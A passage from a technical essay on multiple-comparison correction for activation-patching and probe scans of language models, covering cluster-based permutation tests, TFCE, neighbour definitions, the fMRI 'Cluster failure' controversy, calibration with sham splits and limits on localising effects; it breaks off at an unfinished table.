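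The FieldTrip tutorial notes that the threshold does not affect the false alarm rate, but this holds only if the researcher chooses it without looking at the map. Someone who tries both thresholds and reports whichever finds something has up to a 10% chance of a false positive. Testing each threshold at 2.5% would keep that chance to at most 5%.

A small change in one cell can also merge separate clusters. If token 4 at layer 4 had scored 2.1 instead of 1.1, it would have joined the two patches into a single cluster with a mass of 23.9. FieldTrip has an option to prevent such narrow bridges by ignoring cells that have too few neighbours above the threshold. It would not help much here, because a rule strict enough to remove the bridge would also remove any stripe one token wide, since the bridge and a cell in the middle of such a stripe both have two neighbours above the threshold.

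### Using every threshold at once

Threshold-free cluster enhancement, or TFCE, avoids the choice between 2 and 3 by combining all possible thresholds. Stephen Smith and Thomas Nichols proposed it for brain images in 2009. Each cell $v$ gets the score

$$\text{TFCE}(v) = \int_0^{h_v} e_v(h)^E\, h^H\, dh$$

Here $h_v$ is the cell's own statistic, and $e_v(h)$ is the number of cells in the cluster that contains $v$ when the cluster-forming threshold is $h$. With the usual exponents, $E = 0.5$ and $H = 2$, a cluster with four times as many cells adds twice as much to the score, and a threshold twice as high adds four times as much. The largest scores from the shuffled maps then set the significance threshold, as with the maximum statistic.

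A cell with a z-score of 2.5 and no positive neighbours would get a TFCE score of 2.5³/3 = 5.2. In the invented scan, the cell at token 2 has the same z-score but gets 12.5, as much as an isolated cell with a z-score of 3.35. The cell at token 5, with a z-score of 3.4, gets 17.8, compared with 13.1 if it were isolated. Neighbours raise both scores, but they add more to the score at token 2, which is in the broad patch.

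TFCE removes the cluster-forming threshold and gives a corrected p-value for each cell instead of each cluster, although a cell's score still depends partly on its neighbours. The analyst must still choose the two exponents and define which cells count as neighbours. With $E = 1$ instead of 0.5, the order in the example reverses, with the cell in the broad patch scoring 34.3 and the peak at token 5 scoring 30.1. Smith and Nichols recommended $E = 0.5$ and $H = 2$ for three-dimensional images, whereas a scan of layers and tokens has two dimensions.

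Pernet, Latinus and colleagues (2015), in *Cluster-based computational methods for mass univariate analyses of event-related brain potentials/fields*, tested the exponents on EEG recordings from ten people. They randomly assigned each person's trials to two meaningless conditions 1,000 times and counted false positives. The error rate was close to 5% with $E = 0.5$ and too low with $E = 1$. An earlier EEG study got its best results with $E = 1$, but Pernet and colleagues object that it did not measure the error rate over the whole grid.

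Pernet and colleagues' result may not apply to permutation tests, because they used a bootstrap for TFCE, resampling trials with replacement. A permutation test with exchangeable data applies the same exponents to the shuffled maps as to the real one, so the exponents affect only which effects the test can detect. Pernet and colleagues also found that cluster tests needed 600 to 800 shuffles or bootstrap samples for a stable error rate, so 999 shuffles should be enough.

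Most software approximates the integral. FSL, a common package for brain imaging, adds up the values at 100 equally spaced thresholds. Chen, Weeda and colleagues (2026), in *eTFCE*, compute it exactly, using the fact that a cluster changes size only when the threshold passes the value of some cell. Let $a_1, a_2, \dots$ be the heights at which the cluster containing $v$ changes size, in ascending order and ending at $h_v$, with $a_0 = 0$, and let $n_i$ be the number of cells in the cluster for thresholds between $a_{i-1}$ and $a_i$. With the usual exponents, the integral becomes

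$$\text{TFCE}(v) = \sum_i \sqrt{n_i}\;\frac{a_i^3 - a_{i-1}^3}{3}$$

The scores in the example come from this formula, with $\sqrt{n_i}$ replaced by $n_i$ when $E = 1$. The algorithm sorts the cells from highest to lowest and adds them to the map one at a time, merging clusters when they touch, so one pass finds the clusters at every threshold. On brain images, it took 71.3% of FSL's running time on average. The two gave nearly the same results, and most differences were in voxels close to the significance threshold. The exact version is still the better choice for a model scan because it removes one more arbitrary setting and takes very little time on a grid of 640 cells.

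### Which cells of a transformer are neighbours

Neighbouring voxels in a brain image are physically adjacent, but for a transformer the researcher has to decide which cells count as neighbours.

Adjacent layers at the same token are an easy choice because each layer adds to the vector it receives, so its output tends to resemble its input. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) measured this similarity in two image-processing transformers. Activations in adjacent layers had an average correlation of 0.81 in one model and 0.84 in the other, while the correlation between early and late layers was close to zero. It therefore makes sense to link each cell to the ones directly above and below it, but not to more distant layers.

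The number of rows also depends partly on the researcher's choices. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) records the residual stream twice per layer, before the attention and before the MLP. This roughly doubles the mass of every vertical cluster on both real and shuffled maps, so the test still works. But a cluster size such as "14 cells" means little unless the reader knows how the researcher built the grid.

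Adjacent tokens are a weaker choice of neighbours, because attention can connect a token to any earlier one. The reach of these connections also seems to depend on depth. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) compared attention outputs at 128 token positions. Similar pairs of positions were spread fairly evenly across the text in an early layer and were nearly all close together in a middle layer. In a late layer, the similarity extended over whole sentences. Linking adjacent tokens therefore fits the middle layers best.

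Whether to link adjacent columns also depends on how the prompts are aligned. If the columns of a map stand for roles such as "subject" and "last token", two adjacent columns may be ten words apart in the prompts. If prompts are only loosely aligned, an effect at a single token can spread over two or three columns and become weaker in each. Linking columns would help recover the effect, but better alignment would be preferable. For example, *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026), a patching study of models that read bar charts, allowed only replacement words with the same number of tokens and the same positions as the originals.

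Any rule for linking cells gives the right error rate if the researcher fixes it in advance and applies it to the shuffled maps too. A poor rule makes real effects harder to detect. In the invented scan, linking cells only across layers would split the broad patch into clusters with masses of 11.5 and 4.3. The limit would fall somewhat from 13, but the finding would be lost unless the limit fell below 11.5.

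A sensible default is to always link adjacent layers, but to link adjacent tokens only when all the prompts come from one template or when the expected effect covers a phrase of several tokens. In a patching scan, a researcher could also use the data to choose the links. Let $d_{ic}$ be the effect at cell $c$ for prompt pair $i$. Cells $c$ and $c'$ would be linked if the average of $d_{ic}d_{ic'}$ over the pairs, scaled for the size of the effects, is high, even if the cells are far apart in the text. Flipping the sign of a whole row doesn't change these products, so the links would be the same on every shuffled map and the test would remain valid. This rule would suit attention better than a fixed grid, but it is untested on real scans.

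Missing cells can split a cluster. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) patched a grid of layers and conversation turns to find where a model uses its estimate of the user's expertise. It left out 20.1% of the cells because the probe that measured the effect barely distinguished experts from novices there. A cluster test on such a grid would need to leave the same cells out of every shuffled map.

### Why sensitivity varies across the map

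A cluster test with the right error rate can still be far more sensitive in some layers than in others, because the correlation between adjacent layers varies with depth. Chance clusters are largest where that correlation is highest, and they set the threshold that clusters anywhere in the map must exceed.

An extreme version of the 640-cell scan shows how much this can matter. Suppose that at each of the 20 tokens, the top 16 layers are copies of one another, while the cells in the bottom 16 layers are independent. The test is one-sided, with a cluster-forming threshold of 2. Whenever chance pushes the top half of a column above 2, it creates a cluster with a mass of at least 32, and this happens in 37% of maps with no effect. The 5% limit for the whole map is about 46. A patch of 12 cells in the bottom half with an average z-score of 3 has a mass of 36, so it fails, even though chance clusters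 in that half hardly ever have a mass above 10.

One solution is to test the two halves separately, at 2.5% each, if the researcher has a reason to expect the difference before seeing the results. Another is to compute TFCE scores, rescale each cell's score by its mean and standard deviation over the shuffles, as for probe accuracies, and then take the maximum.

Effects that begin in late layers are also harder to detect. In a 32-layer model, a lasting effect that starts at layer 10 can fill 23 cells of a column, while one that starts at layer 29 can fill only four. If each cell has a t-value of 3, the cluster masses are 69 and 12. A researcher looking for something the model computes just before it answers should use the maximum statistic, or test the last few layers separately.

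Effects of opposite sign cause a similar problem in patching scans. If a patch raises the probability of the answer at one layer and lowers it at the next, the two cells belong to different clusters and neither cluster grows large. Knieper and colleagues warn that, in brain data, cluster tests can mask neighbouring effects of opposite sign.

### Patching several layers at once

Brain imaging software blurs each image before testing it. Sliding-window patching is a rough equivalent for patching scans. The researcher replaces the activations of several adjacent layers together and plots the result at the middle layer.

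Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) popularized the technique in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They added noise to the subject of a factual prompt, such as "The Space Needle", so that GPT-2 XL was less likely to give the right answer. They then restored one original activation at a time and averaged the effects over 1,000 facts into a heat map of layers and tokens. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention block did almost nothing, so for the MLP and attention maps they restored ten adjacent layers at a time, about a fifth of the model. This recovered up to 6.6 points for MLPs, but only 1.6 for attention at the same token. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) used a window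 of five layers by default.

Using a window of layers smooths the map even if the layers' effects are unrelated. If those effects were independent, equally variable and additive, neighbouring rows of a map made with a ten-layer window would have a correlation of 0.9, because they share nine of their ten layers. A single important layer would appear as a stripe ten rows tall. A cluster test on such a map still has the intended error rate, because the shuffled maps contain the same smoothing, but the height of a cluster partly reflects the size of the window.

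Blurring a brain image spreads a signal over more voxels, but patching a window of neighbouring layers together can produce an effect larger than the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL both one at a time and in windows. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint patch gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed single-layer effects. They suggest that a window may block corrupted information from flowing through the patched layers, or that several layers may perform a computation that none can perform alone. They recommend trying single layers first, and using windows only if the single-layer effects seem small.

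*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, patches single activations at every layer and token. Niu and colleagues patched single layers and windows of two and four layers in models with 28 and 36 layers. They based their main comparison across depth on the single-layer results. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) found that no layer or group of layers stood out when layers were patched one at a time. It lists patching spans of layers among the experiments needed to find out whether the processing is spread out or the method missed its location.

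Windows can also span several tokens. *CRAFT* (2026), a study of medical models that read images and text, compared prompts of different lengths, so it replaced activations only near the answer. A window of eight tokens gave the most stable results across layers. Larger windows could produce artificially flat curves because they overwrote unrelated tokens.

A map with similarly high values at every layer deserves suspicion, because a cluster test would join all the layers into one highly significant cluster. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, patching any single layer of StableLM-2 1.6B appeared to restore the right answer completely, even at the earliest layers, and recovery on control questions averaged 138%. The paper concluded that the patching code did not work properly for that model and excluded the model.

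Window size is another setting a researcher can adjust after seeing the map. If maps with different window sizes could each have supported the claim, they all belong in the family of tests for that claim.

### Cluster tests on language models so far

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published cluster test on a grid of layers and token positions. Researchers who correct their scans use other methods. Rahimi and colleagues tested each layer separately and then controlled the false discovery rate, while *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) applied the maximum statistic to a map of 1,024 attention heads. The "cluster bootstrap" in *Encoded Early, Used Late* resamples pairs of conversations to get confidence intervals and does not join neighbouring cells.

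The closest precedent for a probe scan comes from brain research. *The Temporal Evolution of Modality-Independent Representations of Conceptual Categories* (2022) trained classifiers on brain activity at one moment and tested them at another, producing a two-dimensional grid of accuracies. The study compared each accuracy with chance across participants, joined adjacent cells with an uncorrected p-value below 0.05 into clusters, and compared each cluster's summed t-values with those from 10,000 random sign flips. A scan of layers and tokens could follow the same steps, with templates or models in place of participants.

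The closest published example on a language model forms clusters across layers only. For *In Machina N400*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) ran 1,520 sentences through Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Half of the sentences ended in an absurd word, as in "The baker near the school bakes sunlight." At each of the 32 layers, a probe tried to identify the absurd sentences from a single number, the average of all the activations. They computed a t-value at each layer from the five AUCs given by fivefold cross-validation, then joined adjacent layers with |t| > 2.78. They found one cluster, from layer 18 to layer 30, and reported a p-value below 0.001.

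Five folds are too few for a valid p-value that small. There are only 2⁵ = 32 ways to flip the signs of five whole curves. The test used the absolute value of the mass, so flipping all five curves gives the same result as flipping none, and the smallest valid p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. Even a one-sided test could not go below 1/32, or about 0.03. The reported figure may come from flipping signs separately at each layer, which would destroy the correlation between layers and make long clusters look too rare. It could also come from defining the p-value as the share of shuffled maxima that exceed the real one, which leaves out ties and can return zero.

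The signal is probably real, because the AUC at layer 22 was 0.723 with a standard error of 0.014. The evidence for a cluster of exactly 13 layers is much weaker. A better test would swap the "plausible" and "absurd" labels of all sentences about a profession together, retrain the probes at every layer, and recompute the clusters. With ten professions, this would allow 1,024 arrangements instead of 32.

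## How cluster thresholds failed in brain imaging, and how to check a scan

Shuffling takes a lot of computing, so for more than two decades the most common brain imaging software has relied on a formula for how large a cluster can get by chance. Researchers had tested the formula mostly on simulated data. A 2016 check on real brain scans found that false clusters often passed at several times the intended rate. The same kind of check works on a model scan, whatever correction method the scan uses.

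### Three million analyses of tasks that never took place

For *Cluster failure* (2016), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson needed brain scans with no task effects to find, so they used public scans of 499 healthy people resting in the scanner: 198 from Beijing, 198 from Cambridge and 103 from Oulu. They analysed the scans as if these people had been doing a task. One invented task alternated ten seconds of activity with ten seconds of rest, another used 30-second periods, and two consisted of brief events a few seconds apart.

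Each group analysis used 20 or 40 randomly chosen people. Some analyses compared one half of the group with the other (a two-sample test), and others tested whether the whole group's average response differed from zero (a one-sample test). For each combination of settings, the team ran 1,000 analyses and counted how many found any activity. Every such finding was a false positive, so the fraction of analyses with one gives the family-wise error rate. In total, the team ran 3 million analyses, using a permutation test and the three most common software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI.

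| Formula-based test, corrected to 5% | Actual family-wise error rate |
|---|---|
| Single voxels | usually 5% or less |
| Clusters, cluster-forming threshold p = 0.001 | mostly 5–15% |
| Clusters, cluster-forming threshold p = 0.01 | mostly 20–40% |

The two ranges for clusters come from *fMRI clustering and false-positive rates* (2017), a letter by Cox, Chen and colleagues, who maintain AFNI. The 70% rate that the 2016 paper highlighted came from a single combination of settings, in which FSL ran one-sample tests on 40 people from Oulu with little smoothing. In their reply, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson agreed that quoting the maximum had given too pessimistic a picture. The typical rates are still a problem. At the time, the default threshold was 0.01 in FSL and 0.001 in SPM.

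Many researchers instead used an informal rule, with a threshold of p < 0.001 at each voxel and a minimum of ten voxels per cluster. *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015), an earlier version of the study, found that this rule produced a false cluster in 50–90% of analyses with all but one of the tools tested. It also reanalysed real experiments, including a study of word and object processing in which one cluster had a corrected p-value of 0.018 using the formula and 0.249 using a permutation test.

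### Random field theory and its two broken assumptions

The formula comes from random field theory, which treats a brain map as a surface with random heights. Only the peaks rise above a high cut-off, where they appear as separate clusters. A smoother surface has fewer and wider clusters, so the theory can predict their number and size from the smoothness of the map.

White, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging*, give the equations for a flat map, which is easier to follow than a brain volume. Let the map have $V$ pixels, and let $w$ be its smoothness, expressed as the width in pixels of the blur that would produce it. Ignoring the edges of the map, the expected number of islands above a cut-off $T$ is

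$$\mu = \frac{V}{w^2}\cdot\frac{4\ln 2}{(2\pi)^{3/2}}\;T\,e^{-T^2/2}$$

If each pixel has a chance $p$ of exceeding $T$, about $Vp$ pixels do so, and the average island has $s = Vp/\mu$ pixels. The chance that an island has at least $k$ pixels is $e^{-k/s}$, so the chance of at least one island that large is

$$\alpha = 1 - \exp\left(-\mu\, e^{-k/s}\right)$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0.05 and solving for $k$ gives the size a cluster must reach.

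For a map of 10,000 pixels with a smoothness of 10, the theory predicts 0.46 islands with an average size of 22 pixels at a cluster-forming threshold of p = 0.001, and the size limit is 48 pixels. At p = 0.01, it predicts 2.7 islands with an average size of 37 pixels, and the limit is 145 pixels. If the software underestimates the smoothness as 8, the limits fall to 37 and 103 pixels and the true error rates become 8% and 15%, so the same mistake does more harm at the more lenient threshold, p = 0.01.

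Real brain maps violated two assumptions of the theory. The first is that the correlation between voxels falls with distance along a Gaussian curve. The 2015 preprint measured this correlation by shifting 1,000 maps against themselves by 1 to 20 millimetres, and found it close to the Gaussian curve at short distances but higher at long ones. Clusters formed at p = 0.001 are small, so they depend mainly on the correlation at short distances. Clusters formed at p = 0.01 are wide enough for the excess correlation at long distances to matter, which makes large false clusters more common than the theory predicts. According to *Cluster failure*, this departure from the Gaussian curve was the main cause of the errors.

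The second assumption is that the map is equally smooth everywhere, but it was smoother in grey matter than in white matter. False clusters appeared most often in the posterior cingulate, a particularly smooth region, and least often in white matter.

The values at individual voxels did not cause the failures. Pooled over 1,000 comparisons, they followed the expected distribution closely in nearly all the tools. Single-voxel tests were stricter than necessary, and one likely reason is an assumption in the traditional theory. *Precise FWER Control for Gaussian Related Fields* (2023) explains that the theory treats the voxel values as a good approximation to a continuous surface. Such a surface can peak between voxels, where no test is done, so a threshold that allows for those peaks is too high.

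A grid of layers and tokens would break both assumptions more severely than a brain does, because attention can link tokens far apart and adjacent layers resemble each other more at some depths than at others. Shuffles can supply the limit for a model scan, so there is no reason to use random field theory.

### Objections to the study

Flandin and Friston (2017), who develop SPM, replied in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that the failure was narrower than it sounded. They point out that the equations for cluster size are approximations that hold only at high thresholds, so errors at p = 0.01 were predictable. They repeated the two-sample test 1,000 times on the Beijing data with a threshold of p = 0.001 and got acceptable error rates. They suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the threshold is probably too low if clusters have more than one peak.

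This is a fair defence of the theory but a weaker one of how people used it, given FSL's default. Flandin and Friston's rerun also changed the voxel size, which is set when software fits each brain to a template. They used 3 mm voxels, while the original study had used the usual default of 2 mm. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary also titled *Cluster failure*, tried several sizes on 47 resting scans in SPM12. Smaller voxels gave smaller corrected p-values in all 47, on average less than half the original value, although interpolating an image adds no information.

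The effect depended on the software. Cox and Taylor (2017), in *Stability of Spatial Smoothness and Cluster-Size Threshold Estimates in FMRI using AFNI*, repeated the comparison on 78 people. When voxels shrank from 3 mm to 1 mm, AFNI's estimate of the smoothness rose by about 0.4 mm, whereas SPM12's had fallen by 1.6 mm. An estimate that is too low reduces the size a cluster must reach to count as significant, as in the worked example. Recording a model's residual stream twice per layer instead of once is similar to using smaller voxels, but a permutation test adjusts to it automatically.

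Flandin and Friston also objected that the invented tasks had the same timing for everyone. Any regular change in the scans, such as the scanner settling down at the start, could therefore coincide with the "task" in every person, and the reported activity would then be a real pattern in the data. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) tested two new designs in response. Both compared two invented tasks, with longer rests between events, and one also gave each person a different order and timing. Error rates were no lower, and if anything they were slightly higher with the individual timings. The invented timings therefore do not explain why the formula failed, although patterns shared across people did matter for one-sample tests.

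### How much of the literature was affected

The original paper seemed to question all of the roughly 40,000 fMRI studies published by then, and newspapers repeated the number. "There is one number I regret: 40,000," Nichols wrote in the NISOx blog post *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). The journal printed a correction, and Nichols used literature surveys to make a rough estimate of how many papers were affected. About 80% of the papers contained original data, 59% of those corrected for multiple comparisons, 79% of those used clusters, and 24% of those used a threshold of 0.01 or looser, which leaves about 3,500 papers. A larger problem than the one the study set out to measure was that about 13,000 other papers had not corrected for multiple comparisons at all.

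Eklund and colleagues revised the estimate in 2018 to about 2,500 of 23,000 studies, or at least 10%. Many of those findings are probably still right. In another letter on the 2016 study, *Reevaluating "cluster failure" in fMRI* (2017), Kessler and colleagues compared the formula with a permutation method that controls the false discovery rate. Nearly all clusters formed at 0.001 remained significant under the permutation method. Of those formed at 0.01, only clusters with a corrected p-value below 0.00001 reliably remained significant. The 0.00001 cut-off comes from a few data sets, so it is a rough guide at best, but a large cluster with a tiny p-value is clearly safer than one with a p-value of 0.04.

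### When sign-flipping failed

The permutation test kept the error rate close to 5% in all the two-sample comparisons, at either cluster-forming threshold. One-sample tests, which used random sign flips, were less reliable. Cox and colleagues report that their error rate reached 40% in some settings. The error rates were highest for the Oulu scans.

Sign-flipping assumes that errors are symmetric about zero, so in 2018 Eklund and colleagues first tried several standard fixes. They transformed the data to reduce skew, limited the influence of outliers, corrected more thoroughly for head movement, replaced sign flips with a bootstrap, and made the tests two-sided. Some fixes brought the error rate down to 5% in some settings, but none did so in every setting.

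A map of the false clusters revealed their cause. Many of the Oulu clusters lay near the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein along the top of the brain. In many people, fluctuations in the signal there happened to match the invented tasks. A one-sample test cannot distinguish this from brain activity, because it detects only whether people's averages differ from zero in the same direction. A two-sample test subtracts one group's average from the other's, which removes the vein's signal because it appears in both groups.

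The researchers fixed the problem by first cleaning the data with a program that splits each scan into components and discards those that look like noise. The Beijing data hardly needed cleaning. The false positive rate for the Cambridge data reached 5% once the researchers combined cleaning with a two-sided test. For the Oulu data, they also had to retrain the program on hand-labelled components from ten of the Oulu scans.

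Two-sided tests help sign-flipping because they average the two tails of the distribution, which makes the test less sensitive to skew. But they made the formula-based tests worse, because a formula's errors matter more the further out in the tail the threshold lies. A two-sided test at 5% amounts to two one-sided tests at 2.5%. Halving the nominal rate should halve the false positives, but with the formula they fell by only 12%. At a nominal 1%, they should have fallen by 80% but fell by 31%.

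### Patching and probing designs with the same weakness

Patching can also have side effects, because copying in an activation from another prompt can disturb the model whatever the activation contains. Suppose that any patch at a particular cell lowers the log-probability of the answer by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompt pairs. With 200 pairs, the standard error is 0.035 and the t-value is about −2.8. Neighbouring cells are likely to show the same disturbance, so a cluster test with a threshold of 2 would join them into a large, significant cluster. A two-sided test would not help, because the average really does differ from zero.

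| Design | Is a shared artefact a problem? |
|---|---|
| Patching effects tested against zero with sign flips | Yes |
| Patching effects minus the effects of a control patch | No, if the control disturbs the model equally |
| Probe accuracy tested against 0.5, with templates or models as units | Yes, if accuracy without a signal is not exactly 0.5 |
| Probe accuracy tested against shuffled labels | Only if the artefact follows the labels |

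A probe's accuracy can differ from 50% even when there is no signal. Suppose a researcher has 50 honest and 50 dishonest prompts and tests the probe on each prompt after training it on the other 99. The training set then always has one more prompt from the class opposite the test prompt's. A probe that learned only which class is more common would be wrong every time, so its accuracy would be 0%. *The Temporal Evolution of Modality-Independent Representations of Conceptual Categories*, the brain study whose steps carry over most easily to probe scans, tested accuracies against chance with sign flips. A researcher adapting the study to language models should first check the probe's accuracy when the labels are meaningless.

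### Calibrating a model scan

The check that exposed these problems is now an ordinary tool in brain imaging. *Precision fMRI and cluster‐failure in the individual brain* applies it to 16 resting scans from nine people, and *Anatomically constrained volumetric smoothing enhances fMRI reliability while avoiding smoothing artifacts* uses it to test a new way of smoothing that probably violates random field theory. For a model, prompts from a single condition can take the place of resting scans:

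1. Collect prompts from one condition, such as honest answers, and preferably many more than the real scan uses.
2. Draw as many as the real scan uses and split them at random into sham "lie" and sham "truth" prompts.
3. Run the entire pipeline on them, including the alignment of tokens, the exclusion of cells, the choice of probe penalty, the threshold, and the rule for what to report.
4. Record whether it reports anything.
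5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 1,000 runs.

Because there is nothing to find, every report is false. If the true error rate is 5%, the share of runs that report something should fall within

$$0.05 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1000}} = 0.05 \pm 0.0135$$

about 95% of the time. That is roughly 3.6% to 6.4%, or 37 to 63 runs. The range narrows slowly with more runs. *Increasing the reliability of data analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging* gives 3.9% to 6.1% for 1,482 data sets. With only 200 runs it is 2% to 8%, which is still enough to expose an error rate of 20%.

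If the share is above 5%, the pipeline reports false findings too often; if it is below, the pipeline is stricter than it needs to be, as Bonferroni's method is when cells are correlated. The 5% target also applies to a pipeline that controls the false discovery rate at 5%, because that rate equals the familywise error rate when there are no real effects.

The split in step 2 has to assign labels the way the real ones arose. If the pipeline shuffles individual prompts and the sham split also assigns individual prompts, the sham labels are just one more shuffle, and a correctly coded permutation test will give a significant result in about 5% of runs regardless of the data. When the template is the unit of replication, the sham split should give all prompts from a template the same label. The check will then expose a pipeline that wrongly shuffles individual prompts, the mistake that raised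 the error rate to about 45% in the earlier example of ten templates.

A patching scan that tests effects against zero needs a different sham scan. The researcher can patch activations from one honest prompt into another, measure the model's tendency to give a false answer, and analyse the results the same way as in the real scan. If patching shifts the average output even between honest prompts, the pipeline will report an effect in far more than 5% of runs. This check will also reveal problems caused by skewed scores.

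The calibration takes a manageable amount of compute. For patching, the researcher can compute the effects once for a pool of 2,000 sham pairs. With 640 cells, this takes 1.28 million runs of the model, ten times as many as the real scan. Each calibration run then draws 200 pairs from the pool and needs no further patching. For probes, 99 shuffles per calibration run are enough, because a permutation test at the 5% level is just as exact with 99 shuffles as with 999. That still means training 64 million probes, so the researcher almost has to use the shortcut for least-squares probes or do fewer calibration runs.

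Running the whole pipeline also exposes programming mistakes. During the 2016 study, the team found a 15-year-old bug in AFNI's cluster program. Fixing it lowered one error rate from 31.0% to 27.1%, so the bug was only a small part of the problem, although news reports emphasized it.

White and colleagues found a worse error while calibrating a method for imaging mouse brains. They divided normal mice into two random groups, using every possible split of 16 mice and 10,000 splits of 26. The published code they started from calculated the cluster-size limit for a cut-off of 3.09 but formed the clusters at 1.65. Lower cut-offs produce larger clusters, so the p-values were too small.

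The mouse data also show that a result from one field may not carry over to another. Formula-based tests of single voxels had been safe in human brains, but in the mice the Gaussian version had an error rate of 62% for single pixels and 15% for clusters. A version designed for t-values could reach 5%, but it was sensitive to small errors in its assumptions. The permutation test controlled the error rate throughout.

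### What a calibration run cannot detect

The sham split can't reveal unintended differences between the real conditions, because both sham conditions come from the same kind of prompt. If the dishonest prompts all contain the word "pretend", a probe can separate the real conditions by detecting that word. The calibration runs will still pass, because they only compare honest prompts with other honest prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends analysing a network with random weights, which can help with this problem. That analysis can't replace the sham split, though, because a probe can beat chance on a random network even when the pipeline's error rate is correct.

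A pipeline can also pass because it hardly detects anything. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes six ways in which measurements inside language models fail while still returning plausible numbers. In one, random directions matched to the variation in the activations made every real direction look typical. In another, patching effects changed sign erratically because the output was already at its ceiling. Neither fault necessarily raises the number of false positives. Reblitz-Richardson recommends also testing the method on a series of known effects.

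A pipeline that passes the check on one set of prompts may still fail on another. *Increasing the reliability of data analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging* summarises an earlier study of single-person brain scans, in which the same analysis gave a false positive in 72% of scans with an image every second and 18% of scans with an image every three seconds. Images taken closer together resemble each other more, and the software did not fully allow for this. Changing the model, prompt length or template is a reason to repeat the calibration.

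The check covers only the decisions in the code. If the researcher looks at the real map and then picks a different cluster-forming threshold, the 1,000 runs with the original threshold no longer match the analysis. If the choice follows a rule, such as trying two thresholds and keeping the one that finds more, the researcher can add the rule to the pipeline and calibrate the pipeline with the rule included.

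Finally, the researcher can add an artificial effect to a few cells in each sham data set and count how often the pipeline reports cells outside them. This tests whether a real effect in one place causes false reports in another, which data with no effects cannot show. A cell-by-cell method such as the maximum statistic should report any outside cells in at most about 5% of runs. A cluster test will often exceed that rate even when it works correctly, because its guarantee does not cover individual cells.

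## Saying where in the model an effect lies

Reports of a scan usually end with a statement of where in the model the effect lies. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why language models use words that the prompt forbids, reports that the probability of the forbidden word "emerges in late layers". *Alignment is Localized* (2025), whose title states its claim, patches activations between a model and its fine-tuned version one layer at a time.

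When a researcher writes that a signal "emerges at layer 14", readers will understand that layer 14 has an effect, that layer 13 has none, and that layer 14 helps create the signal. A corrected map can show the first of these, but the other two need other evidence.

### What a significant cluster locates

A significant cluster is evidence against the assumption that no cell has an effect, but it doesn't show which cells have one, so a cluster test doesn't show that layer 14 has an effect. Maris and Oostenveld warned about this when they described the test in *Nonparametric statistical testing of EEG- and MEG-data*. *Precise temporal localisation of M/EEG effects with Bayesian generalised additive multilevel models*, by Nalborczyk and Bürkner, quotes their remark that "one cannot quantify the uncertainty in the spatiotemporal localization of the effect".

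FieldTrip's *How NOT to interpret results from a cluster-based permutation test* compares the method to testing whether men's and women's bodies have the same dimensions. A significant result doesn't show that their feet differ in size. The guide advises against writing "we found a significant cluster" in some area between two time points. Researchers can write that the conditions differ, and then describe where the difference was largest. If they chose a region before the test and searched only that region, they can also say that the conditions differ there.

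*Cluster extent inference revisited* (Goeman, Górecki and colleagues, 2022) supports a slightly stronger conclusion, that each significant cluster contains at least one voxel with a real effect. The argument is the same as for the maximum statistic, applied to clusters made up entirely of voxels without an effect. It needs the same assumption about the shuffled data, so FieldTrip's wording is safer when that assumption is in doubt.

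In the invented scan of six layers and six tokens, the broad patch covered layers 2 to 6 at one token and layers 4 and 5 at the next. If the patch is significant, at least one of its seven cells has an effect, but the cell at layer 2 may not, so the researcher can't say that the effect starts there. With the stricter cut-off of 3, the only significant cluster was a single cell, so the researcher can say which cell has the effect.

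Small clusters therefore locate an effect more precisely than large ones, which brain researchers call the spatial specificity paradox. In an example from Goeman and colleagues, 80 people did a memory task in a scanner. One significant cluster of 7,956 voxels overlapped much of the cerebellum but extended outside it, so it was not evidence of activity in the cerebellum. A cluster of 100 voxels did provide that evidence because it lay entirely inside the cerebellum.

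The edges of a cluster are especially unreliable. In *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, Rousselet (2024) simulated 20 time points with a real effect at the last five. The cluster test produced extra false positives at the time point next to the real effect, because noise there could join the cluster. The simulated noise was independent across time points, but adjacent layers of a model are strongly correlated, so the false edge could extend further.

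### Why the first significant layer is usually too late

Many effects start small, and a test misses them until they are large enough to detect with the sample size used. Suppose an effect in the 640-cell scan begins at layer 10 with a size of 0.05 standard deviations and grows by 0.05 per layer, reaching 0.25 at layer 14. The expected z-score is the effect multiplied by the square root of the number of prompt pairs. With the maximum-statistic threshold of 3.48, the first layer we would expect to pass is layer 19 with 50 pairs, layer 14 with 200 and layer 12 with 1,000, even though the model is the same in all three cases.

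In *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data do not establish significance of effect*, Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019) drew attention to unsupported claims in brain research about when effects begin. Rousselet describes their simulation, in which they added an artificial signal to 50 trials of noise from one person's EEG and compared these with 50 trials of noise alone. They repeated this 10,000 times and recorded the first significant moment in each run. This estimate of the onset tended to be late, but it was too early in more than 20% of runs and wrong by at least 40 milliseconds in more than 10%.

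Rousselet repeated the simulation with synthetic noise at a single electrode to see whether other methods did better. The signal began at 160 ms and peaked at 250 ms.

| Method | Median delay | Runs with an onset that was too early |
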